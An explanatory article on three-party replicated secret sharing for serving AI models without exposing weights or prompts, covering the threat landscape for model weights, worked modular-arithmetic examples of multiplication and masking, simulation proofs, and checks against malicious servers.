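# Three-party secret sharing and the non-collusion assumption in confidential serving of AI models

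## Why would anyone hide a model's weights from the company that runs it?

Three-party secret sharing is a cryptographic technique that lets computers process data that none of them can read. A company splits an AI model and each user's question into random-looking pieces and distributes them among three separately controlled servers, which compute the answer together. Cryptographers have studied such methods since the 1980s. The protection lasts only as long as nobody obtains the pieces from two of the servers, so its value depends as much on who runs the servers as on the mathematics.

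### Weights and prompts as secrets

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until they produce useful text, and a fairly short program that applies them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and the largest models take up several terabytes. Running a trained model is called inference. The computer converts the user's text, called the prompt, into lists of numbers, multiplies those by the weights in layer after layer, and produces one word or part of a word. It then repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

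Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without an account, a bill or monitoring. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief also skips the research that produced the model, and many of the model's safeguards reside in the weights. Those safeguards are relatively easy to remove once someone has the file, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as irreversible. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Both statements concern models that developers publish deliberately, but the owner of a stolen model cannot shut down the copy either, and may not know it exists.

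Losing control of access to a model is different from losing its weights, as an incident in April 2026 illustrates. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send prompts to a model. They used it to run Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, for things outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had taken any weights, so the contractors kept the answers they had already received but could get no more. If they had copied the weights, they would still have had the model after Anthropic cut off their access.

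A leaked prompt does more limited damage than leaked weights. It may hold a medical history or a draft contract, and the leak cannot be undone, but it exposes only one record. If an operator reads prompts for a week before someone stops it, that week's prompts are exposed, but next month's users are safe. The weights are the same in every conversation, so an operator who copies them once has the whole model, and a defence that fails for even one day may fail to protect them. However, a stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it, while a medical history can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

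A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without touching its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model very large numbers of prompts and trains a new model on the answers. American security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Secret sharing does not prevent distillation, because the user still receives the answers, so hiding the weights gives only limited protection. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in the matter, wrote in the July statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within months of the American frontier but not level with it. If he is right, stealing the weights would close that remaining gap without the thief having to train anything.

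### Who serves a model, and for whom

Serving a model involves three roles. The weight owner trained the model or holds a licence to it, and wants nobody else to have a copy. The serving operator runs the machines on which the model answers. The user sends prompts and would usually prefer that neither of the others read them. Some users can insist on this. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes versions of Claude for American national-security work that run in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, and states that it does not currently monitor how people use them.

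One company can fill two of these roles, and that decides whether there is anything to hide from the operator.

A laboratory that serves its own model on its own machines has no reason to hide the weights from the operator, because it is the operator. It still has to guard against theft by outsiders or its own employees. Splitting the weights between separately guarded systems could help with both, much as some firms already split cryptographic keys across several environments within one organisation. Users still have to trust what the laboratory says about how it handles their prompts.

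When a laboratory rents a cloud, different companies hold the two roles. The same Anthropic report lists Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as well as directly from Anthropic. Serving a model this way ordinarily means loading the weights into machines that the cloud company owns, houses and repairs. Cloud companies use contracts and technical controls to restrict what their own staff can reach, and they would lose a great deal of business if they were caught copying a customer's model. But all three also compete with the laboratories they host, with large models of their own.

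The conflict is sharper when the model runs on a customer's premises, because the operator is also the user. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a September 2026 blog article, describes an enterprise that wants an AI agent to answer questions about sensitive internal records. The enterprise keeps the records in-house and runs the model there too, which keeps the prompts private. The model provider wants only serving software it has approved to be able to use the weights, even though it does not own the hardware and its staff may never enter the building.

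The last case is the third-party inference company, which runs models owned by others for their users. Much of this business involves models whose weights are already public, so only the prompts need hiding. But a firm that has spent heavily on adapting a model to its own field, or that licenses a closed one, may also want to use such a company's cheap capacity. The weight owner and the user then both have reason to keep the operator from reading the weights and prompts it processes. Secret sharing fits this case best because it hides both by the same means.

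### How well the weights are guarded now

Weights are easier to protect than most industrial secrets because they are a discrete digital object, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts them with research know-how, which spreads through conversations, documents and people's memories. Serving a model weakens this advantage, because every additional cloud, customer site or inference company that runs it holds another usable copy, with its own staff and security.

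Even the places that laboratories control directly are not secure against everyone. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it aims to protect the weights of its more capable models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It placed three groups out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with novel attack methods; about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing; and "sophisticated insiders", defined as those with persistent access, or the ability to request time-limited access, to systems that process model weights. That definition is not limited to Anthropic's own employees, so read literally it could include some engineers at a cloud company, though Anthropic may not intend it that way.

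A serving operator could get around safeguards like those in the same report. There, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, and limits on outgoing traffic slow the transfer of terabytes out of the sensitive systems. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days. That delay is a serious obstacle for an intruder who must send the file across a network the laboratory watches, but much less of one for the company that owns the network or a technician who can open the machine.

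Anthropic has since tightened its controls. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published at the end of August, describes a security-hardening campaign that began in April, after the company concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Among other things, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights.

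Outside assessments are less favorable. Security is usually graded on the five levels set out in an earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), each matched to a stronger class of attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 that put both companies at or just below level 3, enough to keep out criminals but not a capable state. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports the same story as placing both below that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not confirm the story. The exact grade is therefore uncertain, but the broad finding is better supported because it matches Anthropic's own earlier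 statement. By Faisal's account, the company conceded in an August risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods.

This is evidence that the weights are exposed and that the people who guard them expect determined thieves, but not that cloud or inference companies steal their customers' models. The worry about the company serving the model is mostly indirect: the weight owner did not vet its employees, intruders can break in, and a court or government can give it orders.

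### Why ordinary encryption stops short

The obvious remedy is to encrypt the weights, and companies do. Encryption on disk makes the data on a stolen drive unreadable without the key. Encryption in transit similarly protects files moving between data centres and prompts sent from a user's laptop.

Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running. Inference consists largely of multiplying and adding, and ordinary encryption is designed to destroy the relations between numbers that arithmetic needs. If a machine multiplies the encrypted form of 3 by the encrypted form of 5, the result is meaningless rather than the encrypted form of 15. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights into its memory before it can answer anything, and keep them there because it uses them for every word it generates. On a busy service, they stay there around the clock. During that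 time, an operator with full control of the machine can copy the memory, or take the decryption key as the software loads it. The prompt is exposed in the same way, as are the intermediate values, which are everything the machine computes between prompt and answer.

Engineers have three main ways to close this gap. Secret sharing splits the weights and the prompt into random-looking pieces held by several servers, which compute on the pieces without putting them back together. Protected hardware relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator, and on attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running inside. Homomorphic encryption lets a single server calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer.

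### Splitting a secret among three servers

Suppose the owner of a bank PIN, 7306, wants three friends to look after it. The owner draws two random four-digit numbers, say 2918 and 8450, and chooses a third so that the last four digits of the sum are the PIN. The third number is 5938, because the three add up to 17306. These pieces are called shares. Each friend receives two of the three shares, and no two friends receive the same pair. The friend who holds 2918 and 8450 learns nothing about the PIN, because the missing share could be any of 10,000 equally likely values, each of which would give a different PIN. Any two friends together hold all three shares and can add them to recover the PIN.

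Storing a secret this way is simple, but using it without reassembling it is harder. The methods for doing so are called secure multi-party computation (MPC). In MPC, several parties compute a function of secret inputs and learn only the output they have agreed on. In confidential serving, the secret inputs are the weights and the prompt, and the output is the answer, which only the user can read.

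Cryptographers classify the servers in such a scheme by how they might misbehave. A semi-honest server follows the agreed procedure, but its operator tries to work out the secret from the data that passes through it. A malicious server may also send false messages or stop partway. A method that is secure against semi-honest servers may not be secure against malicious ones, and the stronger protection generally takes more computation and communication.

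Both descriptions concern one server at a time. Three-party secret sharing also assumes an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the servers are corrupt at the same time. With three servers, that means at most one.

Collusion breaks this condition. Here the term covers anything that gives one party two servers' shares, whether or not the operators intend it. Two operators might agree to pool their shares, a thief might break into both servers, a court might order both operators to hand over their data, or one company might buy the other. The cryptography can't protect against any of these events, because anyone who holds both shares can combine them. The non-collusion assumption is that no such event occurs.

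Control must therefore stay separate. A unit of control is called a trust domain, which is a set of machines, staff and premises that one party controls and that can fail as a unit. Two of the PIN owner's friends who share a flat and keep their papers in the same drawer are one trust domain, even if both are loyal. Three servers in three countries are also one trust domain if a single company administers them all, because anyone who steals the right administrator's password can collect every share.

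## How can three servers compute on weights that none of them can read?

To answer prompts, the servers must do arithmetic on the weights as well as store them in shares, and that arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition. If the servers can multiply and add numbers held in shares, and get the result in shares too, they can run most of a model without ever reconstructing a weight.

### Sharing a number

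The PIN's owner kept only the last four digits of each sum, which mathematicians call working modulo 10,000. Servers work modulo a power of two, written 2ᵏ. The numbers run from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1, and a result outside that range wraps around, like the hours on a clock. These numbers form a ring, where addition, subtraction and multiplication follow the usual rules but division often fails. Ordinary processors already work this way, because a 64-bit register keeps only the lowest 64 bits of a result. Traditional secret-sharing methods use fields, where division also works. Baccarini, Blanton and Yuan (2020), in *Multi-Party Replicated Secret Sharing over a Ring*, built equivalent methods for rings because ring arithmetic can run faster.

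To share a secret s, its owner draws s₁ and s₂ at random from the ring and sets s₃ = s − s₁ − s₂, so that

s = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ (modulo 2ᵏ).

Server 1 receives (s₁, s₂), server 2 receives (s₂, s₃) and server 3 receives (s₃, s₁). Cryptographers call this replicated secret sharing, because two servers hold a copy of each share. *Efficient Protocols for Binary Fields in the 3-Party Honest Majority MPC Setting* (Savage and Thomson, 2024) uses the same layout. Savage and Thomson wrote it as a proposed internet specification, since expired, while at Meta and Mozilla.

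The wrapping protects the secret by making every value of the missing share equally likely, as with the PIN. Ordinary decimal numbers can't offer this, because nobody can pick uniformly from an infinite range, and an unusually large share could be a sign of a large secret. *PraxiMLP* (2025), a three-party system for small neural networks, shares decimal numbers anyway and accepts a weaker standard, which requires only that the range in which a secret might lie stay infinite or too wide to search by brute force.

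### Adding without messages

A ring with k = 4 contains only the numbers 0 to 15, so the arithmetic is easy to check by hand. Suppose a weight w = 5 has the shares 9, 14 and 14, which add up to 37, or 5 after subtracting 32. An input x = 3 has the shares 7, 2 and 10, which add up to 19, or 3 after subtracting 16.

To add the two secrets, each server adds its shares of the first to its matching shares of the second and sends nothing to the other servers. Modulo 16, the new shares are 9 + 7 = 0, 14 + 2 = 0 and 14 + 10 = 8. They add up to 8, which is the sum of the two secrets.

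Multiplying by a public constant takes just as little work. If every server triples its shares of w, the shares become 11, 10 and 10, which add up to 31, or 15 modulo 16. To add a public constant, the servers change only one of the three shares. Adding 4 to the original first share of w, which servers 1 and 3 both hold, gives 13, 14 and 14, and these add up to 9 modulo 16. If the servers added 4 to all three shares, the secret would grow by 12 instead of 4.

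If a model's weights are already public, the servers can treat them as constants and multiply their shares of the prompt by them without exchanging messages. The servers have to exchange messages when both numbers in a product are secret, as they are when the owner wants to hide the weights too.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Written out in shares, the product of w and x has nine terms:

w·x = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

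Some server has to compute each term, and it can do so only if it holds both of the shares involved. In older systems each server held one share of each secret. *The protocols of Sharemind*, a set of slides on a three-server system of that kind, describes such a layout with numbers modulo 2³². There the term w₁x₂ is out of reach for every server, because w₁ and x₂ are on different machines. Replicated sharing solves the problem by giving each server two shares. Between them the servers can cover all nine terms, for example like this:

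| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | Server 1 | Server 1 | Server 3 |
| **w₂** | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 2 |
| **w₃** | Server 3 | Server 2 | Server 3 |

Each server adds up its three terms. With the numbers above, and working modulo 16:

- Server 1 computes w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ = 63 + 18 + 98 = 179, which is 3.
- Server 2 computes w₂x₂ + w₂x₃ + w₃x₂ = 28 + 140 + 28 = 196, which is 4.
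- Server 3 computes w₃x₃ + w₃x₁ + w₁x₃ = 140 + 98 + 90 = 328, which is 8.

The three results add up to 15, which is 5 times 3, so they are valid shares of the product. But each server has only one of them and needs two to take part in another multiplication. So server 1 sends its result to server 3, server 2 to server 1, and server 3 to server 2.

### Why the servers add shares of zero

Sending those results as they stand would leak information. Suppose server 2 sends its 4 to server 1. The operator of server 1 already knows that w₂ = 14 and x₂ = 2, and knows the formula that server 2 used. That gives the equation

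28 + 14x₃ + 2w₃ = 4 (modulo 16),

in which only x₃ and w₃ are unknown. Combined with the shares on server 1, it implies that the weight minus the input is either 2 or 10. Before the message, 256 combinations of weight and input were possible, and now only 32 are.

Savage and Thomson warn that the recipient of such a message could reconstruct both inputs. A single message usually reveals less than that, as the example shows, but a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the leaks would accumulate. An operator could also learn the input by submitting prompts as an ordinary user. In the example, someone who knows that x = 3 can narrow the weight to 5 or 13 from this one message, and a second known input whose share x₂ is odd would determine which value is correct.

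The servers prevent this by disguising each result with a random number, chosen so that the three random numbers cancel out. These numbers are called shares of zero, or zero-shares. To make them, each pair of servers needs a key that the third server does not know. *PraxiMLP* sets up its keys once, at the start, by having each server generate a random seed and pass it to the next server in the circle.

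For every multiplication, each pair of servers derives a fresh random number from its key. Suppose servers 1 and 2 derive 5, servers 2 and 3 derive 8, and servers 3 and 1 derive 11. Each server takes the number it has in common with the previous server in the circle and subtracts the one it has in common with the next. Server 1 gets 11 − 5 = 6, server 2 gets 5 − 8 = 13 and server 3 gets 8 − 11 = 13, all modulo 16. The three results add up to zero modulo 16 because each random number is added once and subtracted once.

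The servers add these to their local results of 3, 4 and 8, which gives masked results of 9, 1 and 5. Those still add up to 15. Each server now sends its masked result to its neighbour, and at the end every server holds two shares of the product. This is everything that each of them has seen:

| | Shares of w | Shares of x | Numbers from its keys | Own result, plain and masked | Number received | Shares of the product |
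|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Server 1** | 9, 14 | 7, 2 | 5, 11 | 3, 9 | 1 | 9, 1 |
| **Server 2** | 14, 14 | 2, 10 | 5, 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | 1, 5 |
| **Server 3** | 14, 9 | 10, 7 | 8, 11 | 8, 5 | 9 | 5, 9 |

Server 1 received a 1. To remove the mask, its operator would need the 8 that servers 2 and 3 derived from the key they share. Without that 8, every local result from 0 to 15 fits the message equally well. The same holds for the other two servers. *ABY3 Multiplication and Array Shuffling* (Hu, 2024) gives a computer-checked proof of this for semi-honest servers.

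The servers must never use a mask twice, because someone who received two messages with the same mask could subtract one from the other and remove it. They must also encrypt the links between them. Without encryption, a person tapping all three links in the example would see 9, 1 and 5 and could add them up, and the operator of server 1 would need to tap only the link between the other two.

The masks are normally not perfectly random. *Multi-party computation enables secure polynomial control based solely on secret-sharing* (2021), a paper on control systems, describes two ways to make zero-shares. Servers can derive them from keys without exchanging messages, which protects against attackers with limited computing power, or they can exchange new random numbers every time, which requires more traffic but protects against attackers regardless of their computing power. Keys are the obvious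 choice for a language model because it performs an enormous number of multiplications. The secrecy of the weights then depends on an ordinary cipher as well as on the sharing, but this weakens the protection only modestly because the links between the servers already depend on ciphers.

### The protocol's origin and speed

The techniques are fairly old. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki published the general form of replicated sharing in the 1980s, and Cramer, Damgård and Ishai showed in 2005 how parties can produce random shares from keys they already have. *High-throughput semi-honest secure three-party computation with an honest majority* (Araki, Furukawa and colleagues, 2016) introduced the efficient multiplication protocol, which reduced traffic to one bit per server for each multiplication of two bits.

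They worked modulo 2, where each secret is a single bit. Adding two bits modulo 2 is the logical operation XOR, and multiplying them is AND. Any computation can be built from these two, and in this protocol only AND requires a message. To measure speed, the team had three servers encrypt data with AES, a standard cipher, under keys that no single server could read. Three 20-core machines on a 10-gigabit network carried out more than 1.3 million AES operations a second, or over seven billion gates (individual logical steps) a second.

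Araki, Barak and colleagues (2016) report in *Demo*, a companion paper, that this is 14 times as fast as the latest optimised version of Sharemind. Each server stores two bits for every secret bit. To compute an AND gate, each server performs two ANDs and three XORs on ordinary bits, generates one random bit and sends one bit. Because each gate takes so little computation, network speed matters nearly as much as processor speed. Furukawa, Lindell and colleagues (2023) specify in *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority*, the later journal version, that the seven billion gates were AND gates, so each server was sending about seven gigabits a second over a ten-gigabit connection.

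These figures measure how much work the servers finish per second, not how soon any one user gets a result. The servers processed many encryptions in parallel, and the AES circuit in the companion paper took 40 communication rounds, each an exchange of messages that must finish before the computation can continue. On a local network, 40 rounds add almost no noticeable delay. If the servers were in different cities and a message took 20 milliseconds, the rounds alone would take 0.8 seconds. The three test machines also formed a single cluster, which separate operators would have trouble reproducing unless they kept their servers in the same building.

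Nearly a decade later, *ALKAID* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still took one bit per AND gate as the baseline and focused on reducing the number of rounds.

### From single numbers to matrices

The servers follow the same steps for numbers in a 64-bit ring as for bits, except that each sends one 64-bit number per multiplication instead of one bit. *Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2020) used this kind of sharing to classify recordings. It notes that the servers can multiply without public-key encryption, and that three servers allow much faster solutions than two. In *ABY3* (2018), Mohassel and Rindal designed a general three-server framework for machine learning that covers training as well as prediction.

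Sending one number per multiplication would still be far too much data for a language model. A single layer that multiplies a list of 8,192 inputs by an 8,192 × 8,192 table of weights takes about 67 million multiplications. At eight bytes per number, each server would send 537 megabytes to process one word through that layer.

The servers avoid this by adding before they send. Each output of the layer is a dot product. The servers multiply 8,192 weights by 8,192 inputs, pair by pair, and need only the sum of the products. Each server can therefore compute its three terms for every pair, add them all up locally, mask the total with one zero-share and send that one number. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), which applied the method to checking iris scans against a database of millions of people, points out that a dot product of any length requires the same traffic as a single multiplication. The layer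 has 8,192 outputs, so each server sends 8,192 numbers, about 66 kilobytes.

In general, when the servers multiply an m × n matrix of weights by an n × p input, each server sends m × p numbers. The traffic doesn't depend on n, the number of products that go into each output. Longer prompts increase the traffic because p is the number of words or word parts that the servers process at once.

This saving is a large part of the benefit of assuming an honest majority. If a protocol must stay secure even when most of the servers are corrupt, the usual approach is to prepare random multiplication examples in advance and use them up during the computation. According to *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), traffic then grows with the size of the inputs as well as the output, and for a matrix times a single column the method has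 no asymptotic advantage over multiplying the numbers one at a time. A language model does this kind of multiplication when it generates text word by word, with its weights as the very large input. Three servers avoid this extra traffic by relying on two of them to stay honest.

The local work does not shrink in the same way. Each server computes three terms per product, though *Large-Scale MPC* shows how to do this with two multiplications. Server 1 can rewrite its sum as (w₁ + w₂)·x₁ + w₁·x₂, and since the weights stay fixed, it can compute w₁ + w₂ once and reuse it. Each server then does two 64-bit multiplications for each multiplication a single machine would do running the model in plaintext, so the three servers together do six.

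### Fractions and storage

Weights are fractions such as 0.75 or −0.5, while a ring contains only whole numbers. The usual remedy is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every fraction by the same power of two and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for running language models on three servers, gives an example with 18 binary digits after the point, which means multiplying by 2¹⁸, or 262,144. The weight 0.75 then becomes 196,608. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the ring, so −0.5 becomes 2⁶⁴ − 131,072.

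The servers can add encoded numbers without any adjustment. When they multiply two encoded numbers, the result contains the scale factor twice, so they have to divide it by 2¹⁸ and round to return to the normal encoding. They must do this on shares, and dropping the last 18 bits of each share separately does not reliably give the right answer. The rounding therefore needs its own small protocol, as do the operations in a language model that are not additions or multiplications. For a dot product, the servers can round the total once instead of rounding every term.

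The encoding also requires a large ring. Directly after a multiplication, 36 of the 64 bits hold the fraction and one holds the sign. That leaves 27 for the whole part, so totals must stay below about 134 million. Anything larger wraps around to a different number without warning. In the ring of 16, for example, 5 × 3 = 15 fits, but 5 × 4 = 20 wraps around to 4. A 32-bit ring could not hold even the 36 fractional bits.

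Sharing the weights greatly increases the memory needed to store them. In a 64-bit ring, each share of a weight takes eight bytes, so one full set of shares for the 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion weights takes 560 gigabytes. Every server holds two sets, or 1.12 terabytes, which is eight times the size of the original model. The three servers together hold 3.36 terabytes. On AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, the plain model would fit on one chip, while each server would need six, not counting memory for the calculation itself.

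The owner does not have to transmit all of that. Two of the three sets are random numbers, which the owner and the servers can generate from the same short keys. Only the third set depends on the weights, and only servers 2 and 3 need a copy. Server 1 would then receive only two keys, though it would still have to store the expanded shares or regenerate them each time it used them.

### One request from start to finish

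PUMA divides the roles much as confidential serving does, among a model owner, a client who sends the prompt, and three computing servers.

The weight owner acts first and needs to do so only once per model. On its own machines, it encodes the weights as whole numbers, splits each one into three shares and sends each server a different pair. The owner can then disconnect. The servers know the model's design, including the number of layers and the size of each matrix, because they have to agree on which calculation to run.

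When a user types a question, software on the user's device converts the text into numbers, splits them in the same way and sends two shares of each number to every server. If one of the operators of a confidential AI service did the splitting instead, it could read every prompt. By contrast, in the demonstration by Araki and colleagues, which used the protocol to protect the keys of a login system, a proxy program split the incoming requests and reassembled the encrypted results. That was reasonable there because the keys were the secret, and they stayed in shares.

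The servers then work through the model one layer at a time. They start each layer with shares of the weights and of the previous layer's output, and they finish with shares of the new output, which they can use directly in the next layer. In *PUMA*, the servers do this for every layer, including the first step, which looks up a list of numbers for each word of the prompt. An ordinary lookup would show the servers which word they were looking up, so they do that step on shares too.

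At the end, each server holds two shares of the answer and sends both to the user. Combining shares to make a value readable is called opening, and here only the user does it. If the answer were the 15 from the small example, the user would receive 9 and 1 from server 1, 1 and 5 from server 2, and 5 and 9 from server 3. Savage and Thomson have the recipient first check that the two copies of each share match, which exposes a server that alters a share at this last step. The user then adds 9, 1 and 5 to get 15.

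Each piece of the answer becomes part of the input for the next. The user's device can reconstruct each piece from its shares, split it again and send the new shares back, which adds a round trip for every piece. The servers can instead choose the next piece while it is still in shares and continue without the user's device, but then they must also make that choice under the protocol.

The owner or the user can also run one of the three servers, which *PUMA* explicitly allows. An owner who runs server 1 has one fewer operator to trust, but servers 2 and 3 together still hold all three shares of every weight.

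## What can a single server learn or damage?

Over a long answer, each server receives many millions of masked numbers, on top of the shares it already stores. Showing that one message is harmless does not show that the whole record is, so cryptographers use a simulation proof. They write a program, called a simulator, that is given neither the weights nor the prompt, and show that it produces records with the same probabilities as the real ones. An operator can then learn nothing from the real record that could not also be learned from the simulator's output, which contains no information about the secrets.

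### Simulating one multiplication

When the servers multiply w = 5 by x = 3 modulo 16, server 1's record consists of seven numbers: the weight shares 9 and 14, the input shares 7 and 2, the numbers 5 and 11 from its keys, and the message 1 from server 2. Server 1 computes everything else from these. The simulator draws seven random numbers from 0 to 15 and finishes the calculation as server 1 would.

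The two kinds of record match because all 16⁷ possible records, about 268 million, are equally likely for every weight and every input. Any two of the three shares of a secret are random, and so are the numbers from the keys. The only other number in the record is server 2's message, which was 4 + 5 − 8. Server 1 cannot derive the 8, so it sees a message that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15.

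A different pair of secrets can produce the same record. If the weight were 12 and the input 6, the missing shares would be 5 and 13, and server 2's local result would be 12. Server 1 would still receive a 1 if servers 2 and 3 had derived 0 instead of 8.

The same argument covers a chain of multiplications. After each one, Server 1 holds two shares of the product, which again look random to it, and the next multiplication uses fresh masks. Additions involve no messages. Only the user receives the final answer, so the simulator can work without it. *Practical Fully Secure Three-Party Computation via Sublinear Distributed Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, 2019) also covers the case where a server receives a result, as when the user runs one of the three. The simulator is then given the answer and calculates the one missing share so that the shares add up to it. That server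 learns only the answer and whatever follows from it.

Hu's computer-checked proof contains a simulator of this kind. The theorem compares each server's record and the new shares of the product jointly. It covers one multiplication by semi-honest servers with truly random zero-shares. Rounding and the language model steps other than addition and multiplication need their own simulators.

### The key that server 1 must not have

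The proof depends on server 1 not knowing the 8. If its operator obtained the key that servers 2 and 3 share, the operator could remove the mask from every stored message from server 2. If the operator also knew the exact numbers entering a layer with 8,192 inputs, each output would give a linear equation in the missing weight shares, and slightly more than 8,192 different inputs would be enough to solve for the whole layer. An operator who submits prompts as an ordinary user knows those numbers at least for the model's first step. This attack works without anyone handing over a share, so the operators have to guard a key of a few dozen bytes as carefully as the terabytes of shares.

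Boyle and colleagues prove secrecy for both ways of making the masks. Secrecy is perfect when every multiplication uses fresh random numbers, meaning that the real and simulated records have identical probabilities. If the masks are derived from keys, secrecy is computational and depends on a pseudorandom function, a keyed formula whose outputs nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish from random numbers. Anyone who could tell a real record from a simulated one could also break that function.

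Perfect secrecy would double the traffic of each multiplication, because every server would send one extra random number. The version without this extra traffic has to withstand future attacks as well as present ones, since an operator can keep its record for decades.

### Adding errors unnoticed

A malicious server can do harm without learning anything. In the example, server 1 should send its masked result of 9 to server 3. Suppose its operator sends 12 instead and keeps 12 as server 1's own copy. The shares of the product are now 12, 1 and 5, which add up to 18, or 2 modulo 16, instead of 15. Servers 2 and 3 can't detect the change by comparing the one share they both hold, the 5, because server 1 never touched it. If the user later compares the duplicate copies of each share, they also match.

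The cheating operator can shift the product by an amount of its choice, but it cannot choose the result because it does not know the correct value. *Efficient Multi-Party Computation* credits two works from 2014 with the more general observation that, in several natural protocols, any deviation amounts to blind additions to the values being computed.

A server's operator can control what a language model writes by adding to values it cannot see. In its last step, the model scores every word or word part in its vocabulary, and software picks the next one from among those with the highest scores. An operator who knows the order of the vocabulary can raise the score of any of them. If numbers are stored with 18 binary digits after the point, a product has 36 before it is rounded, so adding 100 × 2³⁶ to the product raises the score by 100. That is normally far more than the gap between the scores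 of likely and unlikely words. By repeating this for each new word, the operator could dictate an entire answer to a question it cannot read. If the model acts as an agent, that answer might be a command to delete files.

According to *High-throughput semi-honest secure three-party computation with an honest majority*, the basic protocol preserves privacy even against a malicious server, provided that it runs in the client/server model, where the servers compute and outside clients receive the results. Sending false messages does not help a server unmask the messages it receives.

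The condition fails if the operator also has a user account. Suppose the hidden input 3 came from an earlier multiplication, and server 1's operator shifted it by 1. The next product would be 5 × 4 = 20, which is 4 modulo 16, instead of 15. Subtracting 15 from 4 gives 5 modulo 16, which is the weight. In a language model, the operator could ask the same question twice and change one number entering the last layer on the second run. If its user account received the full list of scores, the differences between the two lists would reveal one column of that layer's weights. Weights in earlier layers would be harder to recover because later layers scramble the effect.

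Even without an account, an operator can learn from how users react to errors it introduces. An error in one factor of a product changes the result only if the other factor is not zero. If a user complains about a garbled answer or asks again, the operator learns that the other factor, which is hidden from it, was not zero.

### Checking the multiplications

Furukawa, Lindell and two colleagues added checks to this protocol in *High-throughput secure three-party computation for malicious adversaries and an honest majority* (2017). The servers prepare triples, each consisting of shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. They then check the real multiplications against these triples. The servers derive the shares of a and b from their keys without exchanging messages, and compute the shares of c with the ordinary protocol.

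Suppose a = 6 and b = 11, so c = 66, or 2 modulo 16. To check a product z of w and x, the servers open the differences w − a = 15 and x − b = 8. These reveal nothing about w or x, because a and b are random and the servers use them only once. The servers then compute, on shares,

z − c − (x − b)·a − (w − a)·b − (w − a)·(x − b),

and open the result. It is zero if both products are correct. Here it is 15 − 2 − 48 − 165 − 120 = −320, which is 0 modulo 16. If server 1 had shifted z from 15 to 2, the result would be 3, exactly the error it had added, and the other servers would stop.

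A cheating server could also corrupt the triples. In *Optimized Honest-Majority MPC for Malicious Adversaries*, Araki, Barak and colleagues describe how the servers guard against this when working with single bits. The servers open a few triples completely and inspect them. They then shuffle the rest at random into small buckets and check the first triple in each bucket against the others. Checking a bad triple against a good one always reveals the error, so cheating succeeds only if every triple in a bucket is bad. A server that corrupts many triples risks being caught during the inspection, while a few bad triples are unlikely to fill a bucket. With about a million buckets of three, the chance of cheating successfully is less than one in a trillion.

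These checks raised the traffic from one bit per AND gate to ten. Araki and colleagues cut it to seven by using buckets of two and shuffling the triples again after the servers had computed the real gates. They also found that the first version spent much of its time moving data in memory during the shuffle. Their fastest version processed 1.15 billion AND gates a second on three 20-core machines, about a sixth of the rate of the semi-honest protocol on similar hardware.

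Boyle and colleagues removed nearly all of the extra traffic by having each server prove to the other two that it computed all its messages correctly. The other two can check the proof because, between them, they hold every share and key number that went into those messages. At most one server is corrupt, so either the server giving the proof is honest or both servers checking it are. The proof uses random coefficients to combine the equations for all the messages into one, which almost certainly fails if any message was wrong. For a circuit with a million AND gates, the most compact version of the proof is less than half a kilobyte.

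The remaining overhead is computation. In the paper's benchmark, a server needed 2.4 seconds to verify about a million multiplications together, or 0.9 seconds in eight groups, which added less than 5 per cent to the traffic. The benchmark used a field of 31-bit numbers. The paper also describes a more elaborate version for rings but does not implement it. A layer with 67 million products per word would need a check designed for whole matrices. Protection against malicious servers exists for language models, for example in a system called Mosformer.

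### Stopping or finishing after a cheat

These checks normally provide security with abort, meaning that if a check fails, the honest servers stop and withhold the answer. A malicious server can still deny service, but it has only a negligible chance of passing off a false answer. The servers may not be able to tell which server cheated, so an operator could interrupt the service repeatedly without being identified.

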